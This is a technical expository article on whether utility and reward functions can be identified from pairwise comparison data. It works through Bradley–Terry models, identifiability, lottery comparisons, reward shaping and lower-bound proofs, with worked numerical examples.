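# Can utility functions be identified from pairwise comparisons? Lower bounds and how they are built

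## Utilities, comparison queries and what counts as learning

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Economists use utility functions to describe a person's preferences, and people who train AI systems call them reward functions. Nobody can observe the numbers directly, so we have to infer them from behaviour, and choices are the simplest behaviour to collect. In a comparison query, a person sees two outcomes and says which is better, giving a one-bit answer. Whether many such answers determine the utility function, and how many it takes, depends heavily on which pairs people see and how they make mistakes.

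The method is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), L. L. Thurstone used judgments between specimens to measure qualities for which no measuring instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (Li and Xu, 2026) lists marketing, transport and recommendation systems among the present uses, and *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) adds kidney exchange. Developers of language models also use the method, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two responses, and the developers fit a reward model (a function that scores responses) to those picks. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

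### Outcomes, features and weights

Suppose a language model's answers are judged only on helpfulness and brevity, each scored from 0 to 1. The feature map φ turns an outcome, here an answer, into its list of scores. For two answers A and B, let φ(A) = (0.9, 0.2) and φ(B) = (0.5, 0.8). A linear utility is a weighted sum of the features, u(x) = w·φ(x). The learner is any procedure that takes in answers to comparison queries and returns a utility function. It is given φ and has to find the weight vector w.

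Ge and colleagues allow only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Non-negative weights mean that extra helpfulness or brevity never makes an answer worse. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes their scale, since doubling every weight would change no preference. In the example, the only unknown is then the weight w₁ on helpfulness, because brevity gets 1 − w₁. The hypothesis class is the set of utility functions that the learner treats as possible. Here it is a line segment from "only brevity counts" to "only helpfulness counts"; with three features it is a triangle, and with m features it has m − 1 dimensions.

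The utility difference u(B) − u(A) equals w·(φ(B) − φ(A)), or w·(−0.4, 0.6). With a linear utility, the preference between A and B depends on their features only through the difference vector (−0.4, 0.6). If the true weights are (0.7, 0.3), then u(A) = 0.69 and u(B) = 0.59, so the difference is −0.10 and A is better. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the difference would be +0.10 and B would be better. The preference changes at w₁ = 0.6, so the learner can infer from a reliable answer of "A" only that w₁ is above 0.6.

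A and B form a trade-off pair, meaning each outcome is better than the other on at least one feature. If B had been better than A on both features, every weight vector in the class would have produced the same ranking. The simplest impossibility proof for this problem relies on this fact.

The utility only has to be linear in the weights, so linearity is less restrictive than it looks. Li and Xu show how to write a curved utility over a single quantity, such as money, in this form by cutting the range into intervals and letting each weight be the rise in utility across one interval. They also recover ordinary ranking by giving every item its own feature, so that each weight is that item's score. These constructions require learning more weights.

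Reward models need shared features because they have too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public chatbot leaderboard, which needed only one score for each of its 130 models and had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N unrelated scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared yet. Shared features make this possible because a comparison involving one response also gives information about similar responses. In practice, the features are embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network computes from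 the text), and a further network often replaces the weighted sum.

### How answers arise

In the noise-free model the respondent always picks the outcome with the higher utility, and tosses a coin in a tie. Real respondents contradict each other and sometimes themselves. The random-utility model allows for this by adding a random error to each utility before the respondent compares them. What matters is the difference between the two errors. If F is the cumulative distribution function of that difference, then

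P(x′ preferred to x) = F(u(x′) − u(x)).

The link function F turns a utility difference into a probability. The order in which a questionnaire lists the two outcomes should make no difference, so F(z) + F(−z) = 1 and F(0) = 1/2. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and in Thurstone's model it is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

For the pair above, the utility difference is −0.10. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that the respondent prefers B is 1/(1 + exp(0.10)), about 0.475. Under Thurstone's model with a standard Gaussian, it is about 0.460. In both models, the respondent picks the worse answer nearly half the time. Even the largest difference the example allows, 1.0, gives a probability of only 0.73 under Bradley–Terry, so the plain logistic link with weights that sum to 1 describes a rather erratic respondent. Li and Xu include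 a noise scale that divides the utility difference before F applies. With a scale of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing B drops from 0.475 to 0.27. As the scale shrinks to zero, the model approaches the noise-free one, and as it grows, every answer approaches a coin toss. Multiplying the weights and the noise scale by the same factor doesn't change any probability, so the learner can interpret the size of the weights only once the scale is fixed.

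The same formula fits more than one explanation of where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues assume that every annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, and that the randomness enters when the developer draws an annotator from the population. Li and Xu consider one decision maker who may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If each pair gets a single answer, the data cannot distinguish these explanations. Sun and colleagues, Li and Xu, and Ge and colleagues all assume that the noise distribution is known, which is a strong assumption when the respondents are people.

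### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues define two kinds of error for a learner. Prediction error, e1, is the probability that the learned utility orders a new pair differently from the true utility, when the new pair is drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs. Because e1 is measured against the true utility rather than the respondent's noisy answer, a perfect learner has e1 = 0 even when respondents often err. Estimation error, e2, is the squared distance between the learned and true weight vectors.

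Suppose the true weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the learner returns (0.9, 0.1). Then e2 = 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Both vectors rank A above B, since both put more than 0.6 on helpfulness. If every pair in the distribution has the same difference vector as A and B, the two utilities agree on every pair and e1 is zero. If the answers are also noise-free, more data from that distribution will not reveal the error. Now take C = (0.6, 0.1) and D = (0.5, 0.6), a pair whose ranking flips at w₁ = 0.83. D scores 0.08 higher than C under the true weights, but 0.04 lower under the learned weights. If one pair in fifty is like this one, e1 is 0.02 and e2 is still 0.08.

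Ge and colleagues find estimation harder than prediction overall, but one error does not bound the other without some condition on the pairs. Suppose the true weights are (0.59, 0.41) and the learned weights are (0.61, 0.39). The estimation error is only 0.0008, but the first weights are on opposite sides of 0.6. If all pairs look like A and B, the learner therefore gets every one of them wrong, and e1 = 1. The error e1 ignores the size of the utility differences, which here are just 0.01 in either direction.

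The source of the pairs matters a great deal. In passive learning, the pairs come from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't control, while in active learning the learner chooses each pair and can use earlier answers to do so. Ge and colleagues argue that RLHF is closer to active learning because developers curate the pairs before they pay for answers. This seems partly right. The developers do choose the pairs, but if they choose them all before seeing any answers, RLHF is closer to the setting of Li and Xu, who study a fixed questionnaire.

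### Identifiable, learnable, efficiently learnable

A utility function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to a stated set of harmless changes. Li and Xu make this precise for noisy answers: the feature weights are identifiable if no two permitted weight vectors give the same choice probabilities on every pair in the questionnaire. In one of their examples, four outcomes have features (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0), and the questionnaire compares only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. No chain of comparisons links the two pairs, but the weights are still identifiable because both pairs depend on the same two weights and their difference vectors point in different directions.

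The phrase "of a given kind" matters in that definition because noise-free and noisy answers let the learner find out different amounts about w₁. Asking about A and B forever with noise-free answers tells the learner only that w₁ exceeds 0.6. If the answers instead follow Bradley–Terry with a known noise scale, the frequency of B settles at 0.475, from which the learner can calculate a utility difference of −0.10 and then w₁ = 0.7.

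The standard notion of learning from finite data is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Ge and colleagues adapt to comparisons. A class of utilities is learnable if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of answers n after which some learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This n may depend only on ε and δ, so the same n must work for every utility in the class and every distribution of pairs.

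A class can be identifiable and still fail a test of this kind. Li and Xu prove that if the weights can be arbitrarily large, any estimator working from a fixed number of answers has unbounded worst-case squared error, even when the questionnaire identifies the weights. A single pair illustrates the reason. With log-odds of 10, the respondent picks the worse outcome about once in 22,000 times, and with log-odds of 100, practically never, so a hundred identical answers fit both. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 prevents this problem, as long as the noise scale stays fixed.

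Efficient learnability also requires that n grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features m. Efficiency here refers to the number of answers, not computing time. If a method needs 1/ε² answers, halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number from 100 to 400. If it needs exp(1/ε), the same improvement raises the number from about 22,000 to about 485 million, which makes the class impractical to learn.

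### What a lower bound claims

A lower bound must cover every learner, including those with unlimited computing power, because showing that one algorithm fails doesn't rule out a better one. Li and Xu state their bound in terms of the minimax risk. A learner's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all weight vectors in the class, and the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error among all learners. If the minimax risk exceeds some number, every learner has an expected error above that number on at least one weight vector in the class.

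Under the bound, every learner does badly on some utility function in the class, but that function can differ from learner to learner. No single function is hard for every learner, because a learner that ignores the data and always returns (0.7, 0.3) is exactly right when the truth is (0.7, 0.3). That learner does badly on at least one other function in the class. The bound doesn't establish how common the bad cases are among utilities that people actually have. It also applies to richer classes. A learner that must handle every neural-network reward must also handle the linear ones, provided that the larger class contains them and that the data and the error measure stay the same.

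Papers differ in what they vary when they define the worst case. Ge and colleagues use a definition that varies both the distribution of pairs and the utility, so a single unfavorable distribution is enough for an impossibility result. Li and Xu fix the questionnaire and vary only the true utility. Their kind of bound is more informative for a survey designer because it applies to the specific survey being used.

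### Errors that the comparisons never expose

If people used a learned utility only to predict further answers to similar questions, a small e1 would be enough. But in RLHF, the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising hard against such a proxy may produce responses that score highly but that people do not prefer.

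The two-feature example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the language model can reach any mix of helpfulness and brevity whose squares sum to 1. The best mix is about (0.92, 0.39) under the true weights (0.7, 0.3), and about (0.99, 0.11) under the learned weights (0.9, 0.1). Optimizing for the learned weights therefore cuts brevity from 0.39 to 0.11 and lowers true utility from 0.76 to 0.73. That loss is small, but the learner could have had a perfect e1 on pairs like A and B up to that point.

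Researchers call it overoptimisation when more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a synthetic experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

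Accuracy on comparisons is a weak guide to how a reward model will behave under this pressure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy levels, a reward model at the first level can improve true reward much more slowly than one at the second, even when the first level is higher. Learning is slow because the first reward model gives the language model's initial responses scores that vary too little. Experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggest that the choice of test pairs also matters. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test set for reward models, was a substantially worse predictor of which reward model would produce the better language model than accuracy on prompts used to train the language model.

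A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. But the constant has to be the same for every output. *ResponseRank* (2025) considers a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. If no shared feature ties the two domains together, adding 5 to the score of every poem changes none of the recorded comparisons, but it can reverse the order of a poem and a program.

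## Utilities that give the same answer to every comparison

Adding 5 to every poem's score changes none of the answers if nobody compares a poem with a program. Some other changes to a utility function leave every answer the same even when a respondent who never errs compares every pair of outcomes.

Suppose three items have utilities (1, 2, 10) under one function, u, and (1, 9, 10) under another, v. Under both functions, item 3 beats items 1 and 2, and item 2 beats item 1. These are the only possible comparisons, so a learner with noise-free answers can't tell u from v, however often it asks.

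The same is true of any two utility functions linked by a strictly increasing transformation. If f is strictly increasing, then f(u(x)) exceeds f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) exceeds u(y), so replacing u with f(u) changes no answer. Conversely, if u and v agree on every pair, including ties, then the function f that sends each value u(x) to v(x) is strictly increasing. In the example, f sends 1 to 1, 2 to 9 and 10 to 10. It is well defined because outcomes that tie under u also tie under v, and it is strictly increasing because a higher u always comes with a higher v. Noise-free comparisons therefore identify a utility function only up to a strictly increasing transformation. Economists call such information ordinal. They call information cardinal if the sizes of the differences are also meaningful.

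### Comparing lotteries

The difference between u and v starts to matter once chance is involved, as in a choice between item 2 for certain and a coin toss between items 1 and 3. The toss has an expected utility of 5.5 under both functions, but item 2 is worth 2 under u and 9 under v. The respondent therefore prefers the toss if their utility function is u, and item 2 if it is v.

Lottery questions work because they compare one utility difference with another. The learner can rescale utility so that item 1 is at 0 and item 3 is at 1, then offer a choice between item 2 and a lottery that yields item 3 with probability p and item 1 otherwise. A respondent who maximises expected utility is indifferent when p equals item 2's rescaled utility, which is (2 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 1/9 under u and 8/9 under v. From each noise-free answer, the learner can tell whether p is above or below the indifference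 point, so ten questions that each halve the remaining interval locate it to within about 0.001. The learner can place any other item in the same way.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, and no lottery question can correct them. If we multiply every utility by a positive number a and add a constant b, the expected utility of every lottery goes from E to aE + b, and the order of the lotteries stays the same. Any other transformation would move at least one indifference point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that, in general, comparisons of lotteries identify utility up to scale and an additive constant. The theorem assumes that the respondent values lotteries by their expected utility. If people weigh probabilities in some other way, an indifference point of 1/9 reflects both how much they like item 2 and how they feel about gambling.

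### What a known link adds

Mistakes can take the place of lotteries. Under Bradley–Terry with a noise scale of 1, the respondent prefers item 2 to item 1 with probability σ(1) = 0.731 under u and σ(8) = 0.9997 under v. If item 1 wins a quarter of the time, v is out of the question. As with A and B earlier, the learner can also calculate the utility difference from the frequency, since

u(x′) − u(x) = log(P/(1 − P)),

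where P is the probability that the respondent prefers x′. Any known, strictly increasing link permits the same calculation with its own inverse. This explains the odd fact that an error-prone respondent can be more informative than a perfect one.

The calculation needs a lot of data when the difference is large, because mistakes are then rare (about one answer in 3,000 under v). It also works only if the learner knows the noise scale.

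Even with a known scale, one constant always remains free, because the formula uses only differences between utilities. The utilities (101, 102, 110) give the same probabilities as (1, 2, 10). The number of free constants depends on which items people compare. In a graph with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that somebody has compared, the log-odds add up along the lines. For example, with utilities (1, 2, 10), item 3 has log-odds of 9 against item 1 and 8 against item 2, so item 2 must have log-odds of 1 against item 1, even if nobody has compared them. (This doesn't work with noise-free answers, because two wins for item 3 don't determine the order of the other two.) The learner can therefore work out every difference within a connected group of items but none between groups, so each group has its own free constant.

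In RLHF, annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate group. Three prompts with four responses each have twelve scores. The comparisons can determine nine independent differences between these scores, leaving three constants free, one for each prompt. These constants don't affect which response is best for a given prompt, but they matter for trade-offs across prompts and for how much a user would pay for a better answer. One comparison between responses to different prompts would remove one constant. Shared features can sometimes remove a constant without a cross-prompt comparison, as in Li and Xu's example of two unlinked pairs that depend on the same two weights.

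### What the hypothesis class removes

So far, the learner has treated every assignment of numbers to items as possible. A narrower hypothesis class can rule out some of the utilities that comparisons can't distinguish. For example, squaring a positive linear utility preserves the order of all outcomes, but the square is not a weighted sum of the features, so a learner restricted to linear utilities never considers it. The weights must also sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

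In the example with helpfulness and brevity, the noise-free answer for A and B put the weight on helpfulness above 0.6. The preference between C and D flips at a weight of 0.83, and with true weights (0.7, 0.3) the respondent picks D, so the weight must also be below 0.83. Every other trade-off pair has its own flipping point, and the answer shows which side of it the weight is on. If the flipping points come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, 0.7 is the only weight consistent with all the answers.

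The argument extends to any number of features. Let w and w′ be different weight vectors that each sum to 1, and let d = w/‖w‖ − w′/‖w′‖. Since w and w′ point in different directions, w·d is positive and w′·d is negative. The two weight vectors therefore give opposite answers for any pair of outcomes whose difference vector points in the direction of d or close to it. If the available difference vectors come arbitrarily close to every direction, each wrong weight vector gives a wrong answer for some pair, and only the correct one remains.

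Expected utility over a fixed list of prizes is also linear, with the lottery's probabilities as the features and the prizes' utilities as the weights. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, normalise the prize utilities so that they sum to zero and have length 1 as a vector. This turns u into about (−0.48, −0.33, 0.81) and v into (−0.81, 0.33, 0.48), and rich enough comparisons of lotteries leave only one such vector. The lotteries can all come from a small region of the possible probabilities, provided that probability can shift in every direction within it.

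With weights (0.7, 0.3), the respondent would give up about 0.43 points of helpfulness for one point of brevity, and noise-free comparisons reveal this rate. The utility exp(w·φ(x)) implies the same rate and the same answer to every comparison as the linear utility w·φ(x). If a fitted linear utility implies that one improvement is worth twice as much as another, that claim therefore rests on the assumption of linearity, which noise-free comparisons of riskless outcomes cannot test.

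### Fitting more data without getting closer

Narrowing the candidates to a single vector takes infinitely many comparisons, and real datasets are finite. Chambers and colleagues show with a simple example that a preference may fit more and more answers without approaching the true one.

Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the respondent always prefers the larger number. The experimenter asks about more and more pairs but never uses 0. After any finite number of questions, there is a smallest number used so far, say 0.01. Now suppose a utility function falls linearly from 1 at the outcome 0 to 0 at the outcome 0.01, then rises linearly to 1 at the outcome 1. It fits every recorded answer because it rises everywhere from 0.01 upwards. But it ranks the outcome 0 as equal to the best outcome, although the respondent considers it the worst. If the experimenter later asks about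 0.001, moving the function's lowest point closer to 0 restores the fit. The fitted preferences converge as the number of questions grows, but they converge to a relation in which 0 ties with every other outcome.

The infinite dataset does not have this defect. Someone who knew the answers for all pairs of positive numbers, and assumed that the preference is continuous, could conclude that 0 is the worst outcome. So the preference is identifiable in the limit, but a learner that picks any continuous preference consistent with its data can still be wrong at every finite stage. More generally, Chambers and colleagues report that for any true preference and any questions, some sequence of preferences fits all the data at each stage and converges to total indifference.

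Three conditions together restore convergence. The first is technical and holds for any closed region of ordinary Euclidean space. The second is that every preference in the hypothesis class, here a set of preferences, is locally strict, and that the class is closed. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, some outcome arbitrarily close to x is strictly better than some outcome arbitrarily close to y. This rules out thick bands of indifference. The class is closed if every convergent sequence of its members has its limit in the class. The third condition is that the outcomes used in the questions eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible outcome, and that the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of outcomes used.

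The example fails the second condition. Its hypothesis class contains all locally strict preferences, but the limit isn't locally strict. Under the limit preference, 0 is at least as good as 1, but no outcome close to 0 is strictly better than any outcome close to 1. Restricting the class to preferences for larger numbers would have excluded the dipping utilities.

Under the three conditions, the experimenter can pick any preference in the class that fits the data at each stage, and the picks will always converge to the same limit. That limit is the respondent's true preference if the class contains it. The picks converge because two different locally strict preferences disagree strictly about a whole neighbourhood of pairs, and the experimenter must eventually ask about a pair in that neighbourhood. This holds even though the experimenter infers from a choice of x over y only that x is at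 least as good as y. With so weak an inference, total indifference would fit any dataset if the class allowed it.

Several familiar classes satisfy the second condition. One is the class of all expected-utility preferences over a finite list of prizes, except total indifference. For this class, if the other two conditions also hold, the fitted prize utilities, normalised as above, converge to the true ones. Another is the class of preferences over bundles of goods in which more of every good is always better and a weak form of transitivity holds. Requiring full transitivity would violate the condition, because a sequence of transitive preferences can converge to one in which x ties with y and y ties with z but x does not tie with z.

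Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes. The experimenter draws outcomes at random, and the respondent picks the better one with a probability that is above one half but can otherwise vary freely from pair to pair. The learner returns the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest answers. With the same conditions on the class, and if ties almost never come up, this estimate converges in probability to the true preference. The learner doesn't need to know how the errors arise. But unlike under Bradley–Terry, the learner can tell from a frequency of 0.731 only which outcome is better, not by how much, because the error rate can vary freely.

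Their guarantee on the number of answers needed is weak. For expected utility with three prizes, lotteries drawn uniformly and an error rate bounded away from one half, the number that guarantees an estimate within η of the true normalised utilities grows like 1/η¹⁶. Halving η multiplies this number by about 65,000. But this is an upper limit on what one estimator requires, so it doesn't prove that any learner needs that many.

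### When the preference converges and the utility doesn't

A learner may want the utility numbers as well as the order, for instance to measure how much risk someone will accept. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that knowing the preference exactly isn't always enough. In the paper's example, the fitted preference equals the true one at every stage, but the fitted utilities still converge to something useless.

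We can reproduce it with lotteries over the three items. We divide u = (1, 2, 10) by a positive number k, then add the same constant to all three entries so that the vector has length 1. This changes only the scale and the constant, so every such vector represents the same preference over lotteries. The vector is about (0.543, 0.553, 0.633) for k = 100 and (0.577, 0.577, 0.578) for k = 10,000. As k grows, the three entries approach the same value, and the limit describes a respondent who is indifferent among the items.

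The problem arises because the normalisation fixes only the vector's length, so a constant added to every entry can make up nearly all of that length. If the entries must also sum to zero, each preference has just one vector, and the vectors converge whenever the preferences do.

Chambers and colleagues study choices between plans that pay a money lottery in each state of the world. They fix the utility of the lowest payoff at 0 and that of the highest at 1, and they assume that people never prefer a plan that pays less in every state and value plain lotteries by expected utility. Under these assumptions, the utilities converge whenever the preferences do. The result also covers people who are averse to unknown probabilities. For many models of such people, it recovers both their utility of money and the way they combine the different states.

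Without a normalisation, convergence depends on which utility function the learner picks to represent each fitted preference. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves that if preferences are continuous and always favour more, then for any utility function representing the true preference, some choice of fitted utilities converges to that function. An arbitrary choice may not converge at all.

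### Rewards over time

An agent that acts over many steps receives a reward at each one, and the people who train it often want to learn these rewards from comparisons of whole sequences of steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what such comparisons leave undetermined. There, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ with some probability and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is an endless sequence of such steps. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, once for every step of delay. The respondent compares trajectories by their returns, so the return takes the place of utility, and the learner has to work back from it to R.

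Many reward functions produce the same returns. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Terminal states, where the episode has ended, have potential zero. If γ is 0.9 and a trajectory passes once through a state with potential 10, while all other potentials are zero, the step into that state gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next step loses 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the return stays the same. Over a complete trajectory, all the added terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted from the return.

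The table lists what Skalse and colleagues prove about five kinds of comparison. The results assume unlimited data and, in the noisy cases, a Bradley–Terry respondent whose noise scale is known. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The last column is about finding an optimal policy for the environment where the comparisons took place.

| What the respondent compares | What stays undetermined in R | Enough for an optimal policy? |
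|---|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, noise-free | The same, and the scale of R | Yes |
| Fragments, noise-free | At least the scale of R and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments much more | Not always |
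| Whole trajectories, noise-free | At least potential shaping as above, the scale of R and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |

The proof for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories inverts the link to calculate how much each trajectory's return differs from that of one reference trajectory. This gives all returns up to a common constant. Shifting all returns by a constant is the same as potential shaping with that constant as the potential of every starting state. If respondents compared only trajectories with the same starting state, these potentials could differ between starting states, just as each prompt had its own constant.

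Adding a constant to every reward can change comparisons if episodes can end, but not if they all continue forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the return of every endless episode by 10. It raises the return of a one-step episode by 1 and that of a three-step episode by 2.71, which makes longer episodes look better.

Comparisons of fragments leave less ambiguity about the reward because they include a fragment with no steps. This empty fragment has a return of zero, so the learner can calculate the reward of any single step from how often the respondent prefers that step to the empty fragment. With a noise scale of 1, a frequency of 0.731 means a reward of 1. It is unclear how a human annotator would interpret a choice between a step and nothing.

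Without noise, how much comparisons reveal about R depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that noise-free comparisons of fragments always reveal how the rewards of possible steps rank and which of them are zero, but never the scale of R. In some environments they reveal everything except the scale. Suppose there is one state, with one action that earns 1 and another that earns 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Adding up rewards over time reveals their relative sizes here, as lotteries did earlier. In other environments the comparisons reveal only the ranking and the zeros. If a single step earns a positive reward and every later step earns zero, changing that reward from 1 to 1,000 would not change any comparison.

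Skalse and colleagues give only a lower bound on the ambiguity that remains after noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories. They note that the ambiguity exceeds this bound in some environments, and they leave its exact extent open.

Most of these ambiguities don't matter if the goal is only to find an optimal policy. Multiplying R by a positive number preserves the ranking of all policies. Potential shaping does too, because it lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. Rewards for steps that the agent can never take don't affect its return.

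Noise-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined when they reveal the order of the rewards but not their relative size. Suppose an agent makes one decision and the episode then ends. The safe action gives a reward of 2, and the risky action gives 1 or 10 with equal probability. The best policy is to take the risk. If we replace the 2 with 9, the order of all trajectories and fragments stays the same, but the safe action is now better. These are the functions u and v again, with the coin toss now part of the environment. If each action always led to the same result, the order would be enough, since the agent could choose the best trajectory within reach.

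Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing exactly how the noise works. Other kinds of decision noise may not reveal the size of reward differences. The "yes" entries in the table may also no longer be correct if the agent moves to a new environment. Potential shaping remains harmless there as long as the discount factor is the same. But a step unreachable during training may be easy to reach in the new environment, and the comparisons don't constrain the reward that the learner assigned to it.

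## Two utilities and comparisons that reveal nothing

A rich enough set of comparisons identifies a linear utility because every wrong weight vector gets at least one of them wrong. A passive learner may not see such a set, because its pairs are drawn from a distribution it doesn't control. Ge and colleagues prove that under some distributions the learner does no better than it would with no data, even when the answers are noise-free. Their proof takes only a few lines and gives the simplest lower bound for this problem.

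Suppose that in every pair the respondent sees, the second outcome, x′, is better than the first, x, on every feature. With helpfulness and brevity as the features, x might score (0.3, 0.4) and x′ (0.5, 0.9), which gives a difference vector of (0.2, 0.5). The utility difference is then 0.2 if only helpfulness counts, 0.5 if only brevity counts, and something in between for all other weights. The respondent therefore picks x′ whatever their weights in the class. The same is true of every other pair, so the answers reveal nothing about the weights, however many are collected.

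Suppose one respondent cares only about helpfulness, so w = (1, 0), and another cares only about brevity, so w′ = (0, 1). These vectors are √2 apart. Both respondents give the same answers, so the learner's estimate has the same probability distribution in both cases. The estimate is random because the pairs are random and the learner may also randomize. No estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both vectors, because the vectors would then be less than √2 apart. Since e2 is the squared distance, at most one of the two errors can be below 1/2.

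Let p be the probability that e2 is below 1/2 when the truth is w, and p′ the same probability when the truth is w′. No estimate can have e2 below 1/2 for both w and w′, and the estimate has the same distribution in both cases, so p + p′ is at most 1. Therefore p or p′ is at most 1/2, which means that for at least one of the respondents, e2 is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for any number of answers, so more data can't help.

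A learner that always returns (1, 0) has an e2 of 0 for the first respondent and 2 for the second. If it chooses between the two vectors by tossing a coin, its e2 is 2 half the time for each respondent. If it returns (1/2, 1/2), its e2 is 1/2 for both.

### Which tolerances the proof covers

Ge and colleagues state the theorem for every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1, but their proof covers only values below 1/2, and the statement is false for some larger values. With two features, the guess (1/2, 1/2) has an e2 of 2(w₁ − 1/2)², which is at most 1/2. A learner that always makes this guess therefore meets any tolerance of 1/2 or more without looking at the data. With m features, weighting them all equally gives an e2 of at most 1 − 1/m, which is 0.9 for ten features.

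Large values of δ cause a similar problem. With two features, a learner can toss a coin to choose between the guesses (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4). Whatever the true weights are, one of these guesses has an e2 of at most 1/8, so the learner meets ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/2, again without data. A proof with one hypothesis per feature, instead of two, does reach some larger values of δ.

There doesn't seem to be a corrected version. A 2025 list of publications by Ge gives only the 2024 workshop paper and a one-page conference abstract.

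The error doesn't affect the main conclusion. Learnability requires success at every ε and δ, so failure below 1/2 is enough to rule it out.

### The weights that remain possible

Ge and colleagues explain the result with the version space, the set of weight vectors that fit all the answers so far. With three features, it starts as the whole triangle of permitted weights. For each pair, the weights that would make the two outcomes tie lie on a straight line, and a noise-free answer eliminates everything on one side of it. The line for a trade-off pair cuts through the triangle. If one outcome is better on every feature, the line misses the triangle, and the answer eliminates nothing.

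The comparisons reveal nothing only because the learner's hypothesis class already assumes that extra helpfulness and brevity are good. If the weights on these two features could have either sign, the same answers would be informative. Enough pairs of this kind would eliminate three quarters of the possible directions for the weight vector, leaving only those with non-negative weights.

A trade-off pair in the data isn't enough either. Ge and colleagues also describe a distribution that supplies the same pair every time. If that pair is A and B from the earlier example and the respondent prefers B, the learner learns only that w₁ is below 0.6. The vectors (0, 1) and (0.58, 0.42) both remain possible, and the squared distance between them is about 0.67. By the same argument as before, any learner has an e2 of at least 0.17 with probability at least 1/2 for one of them.

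The general method is to find two weight vectors, a distance D apart, that imply the same answer for every pair the distribution can supply. Any learner then has an e2 of at least D²/4 with probability at least 1/2 for at least one of the two vectors. The two most distant vectors in the same version space give the largest bound. With two features, this bound can't be improved, because the version space is an interval and its midpoint is never more than D/2 from the truth.

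### When a few pairs are informative

Most distributions contain some pairs that distinguish w from w′. With noise-free answers, these are the pairs that the two vectors rank in opposite orders or that tie under only one of them. They form the disagreement region of w and w′. Let q be the probability that a random pair falls in this region.

If the learner draws n independent pairs, the probability that all of them miss the region is (1 − q)ⁿ. When that happens, w and w′ imply the same answers, and the two-hypothesis argument applies as before. For one of the two vectors, then, e2 is at least D²/4 with probability at least

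(1 − q)ⁿ / 2.

The theorem is the case q = 0. If q is 1 in 1,000, there is an even chance that the learner has seen no informative pair after 693 pairs, so the probability of a large error is at least 1/4. Reducing this probability to 5% takes at least about 2,300 pairs. In general, the required number of pairs grows in proportion to 1/q.

Excluding distributions that have no trade-off pairs is not enough to make learning possible. PAC learning requires one sample size n that works for every permitted distribution, and for any n there is a distribution in which only one pair in 100n is a trade-off pair. The learner then has a 99% chance of seeing none. To avoid this, every permitted distribution would need to contain at least some fixed share of trade-off pairs.

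How bad a small q is depends on how far apart w and w′ are. Suppose the difference vectors point in uniformly random directions. The two answers depend only on a difference vector's projection onto the plane of w and w′, and the direction of that projection is uniform on a circle. The answers differ if this direction falls in one of two opposite arcs, each as wide as the angle θ between w and w′. The arcs cover 2θ of the circle's 2π, so q = θ/π, whatever the number of features.

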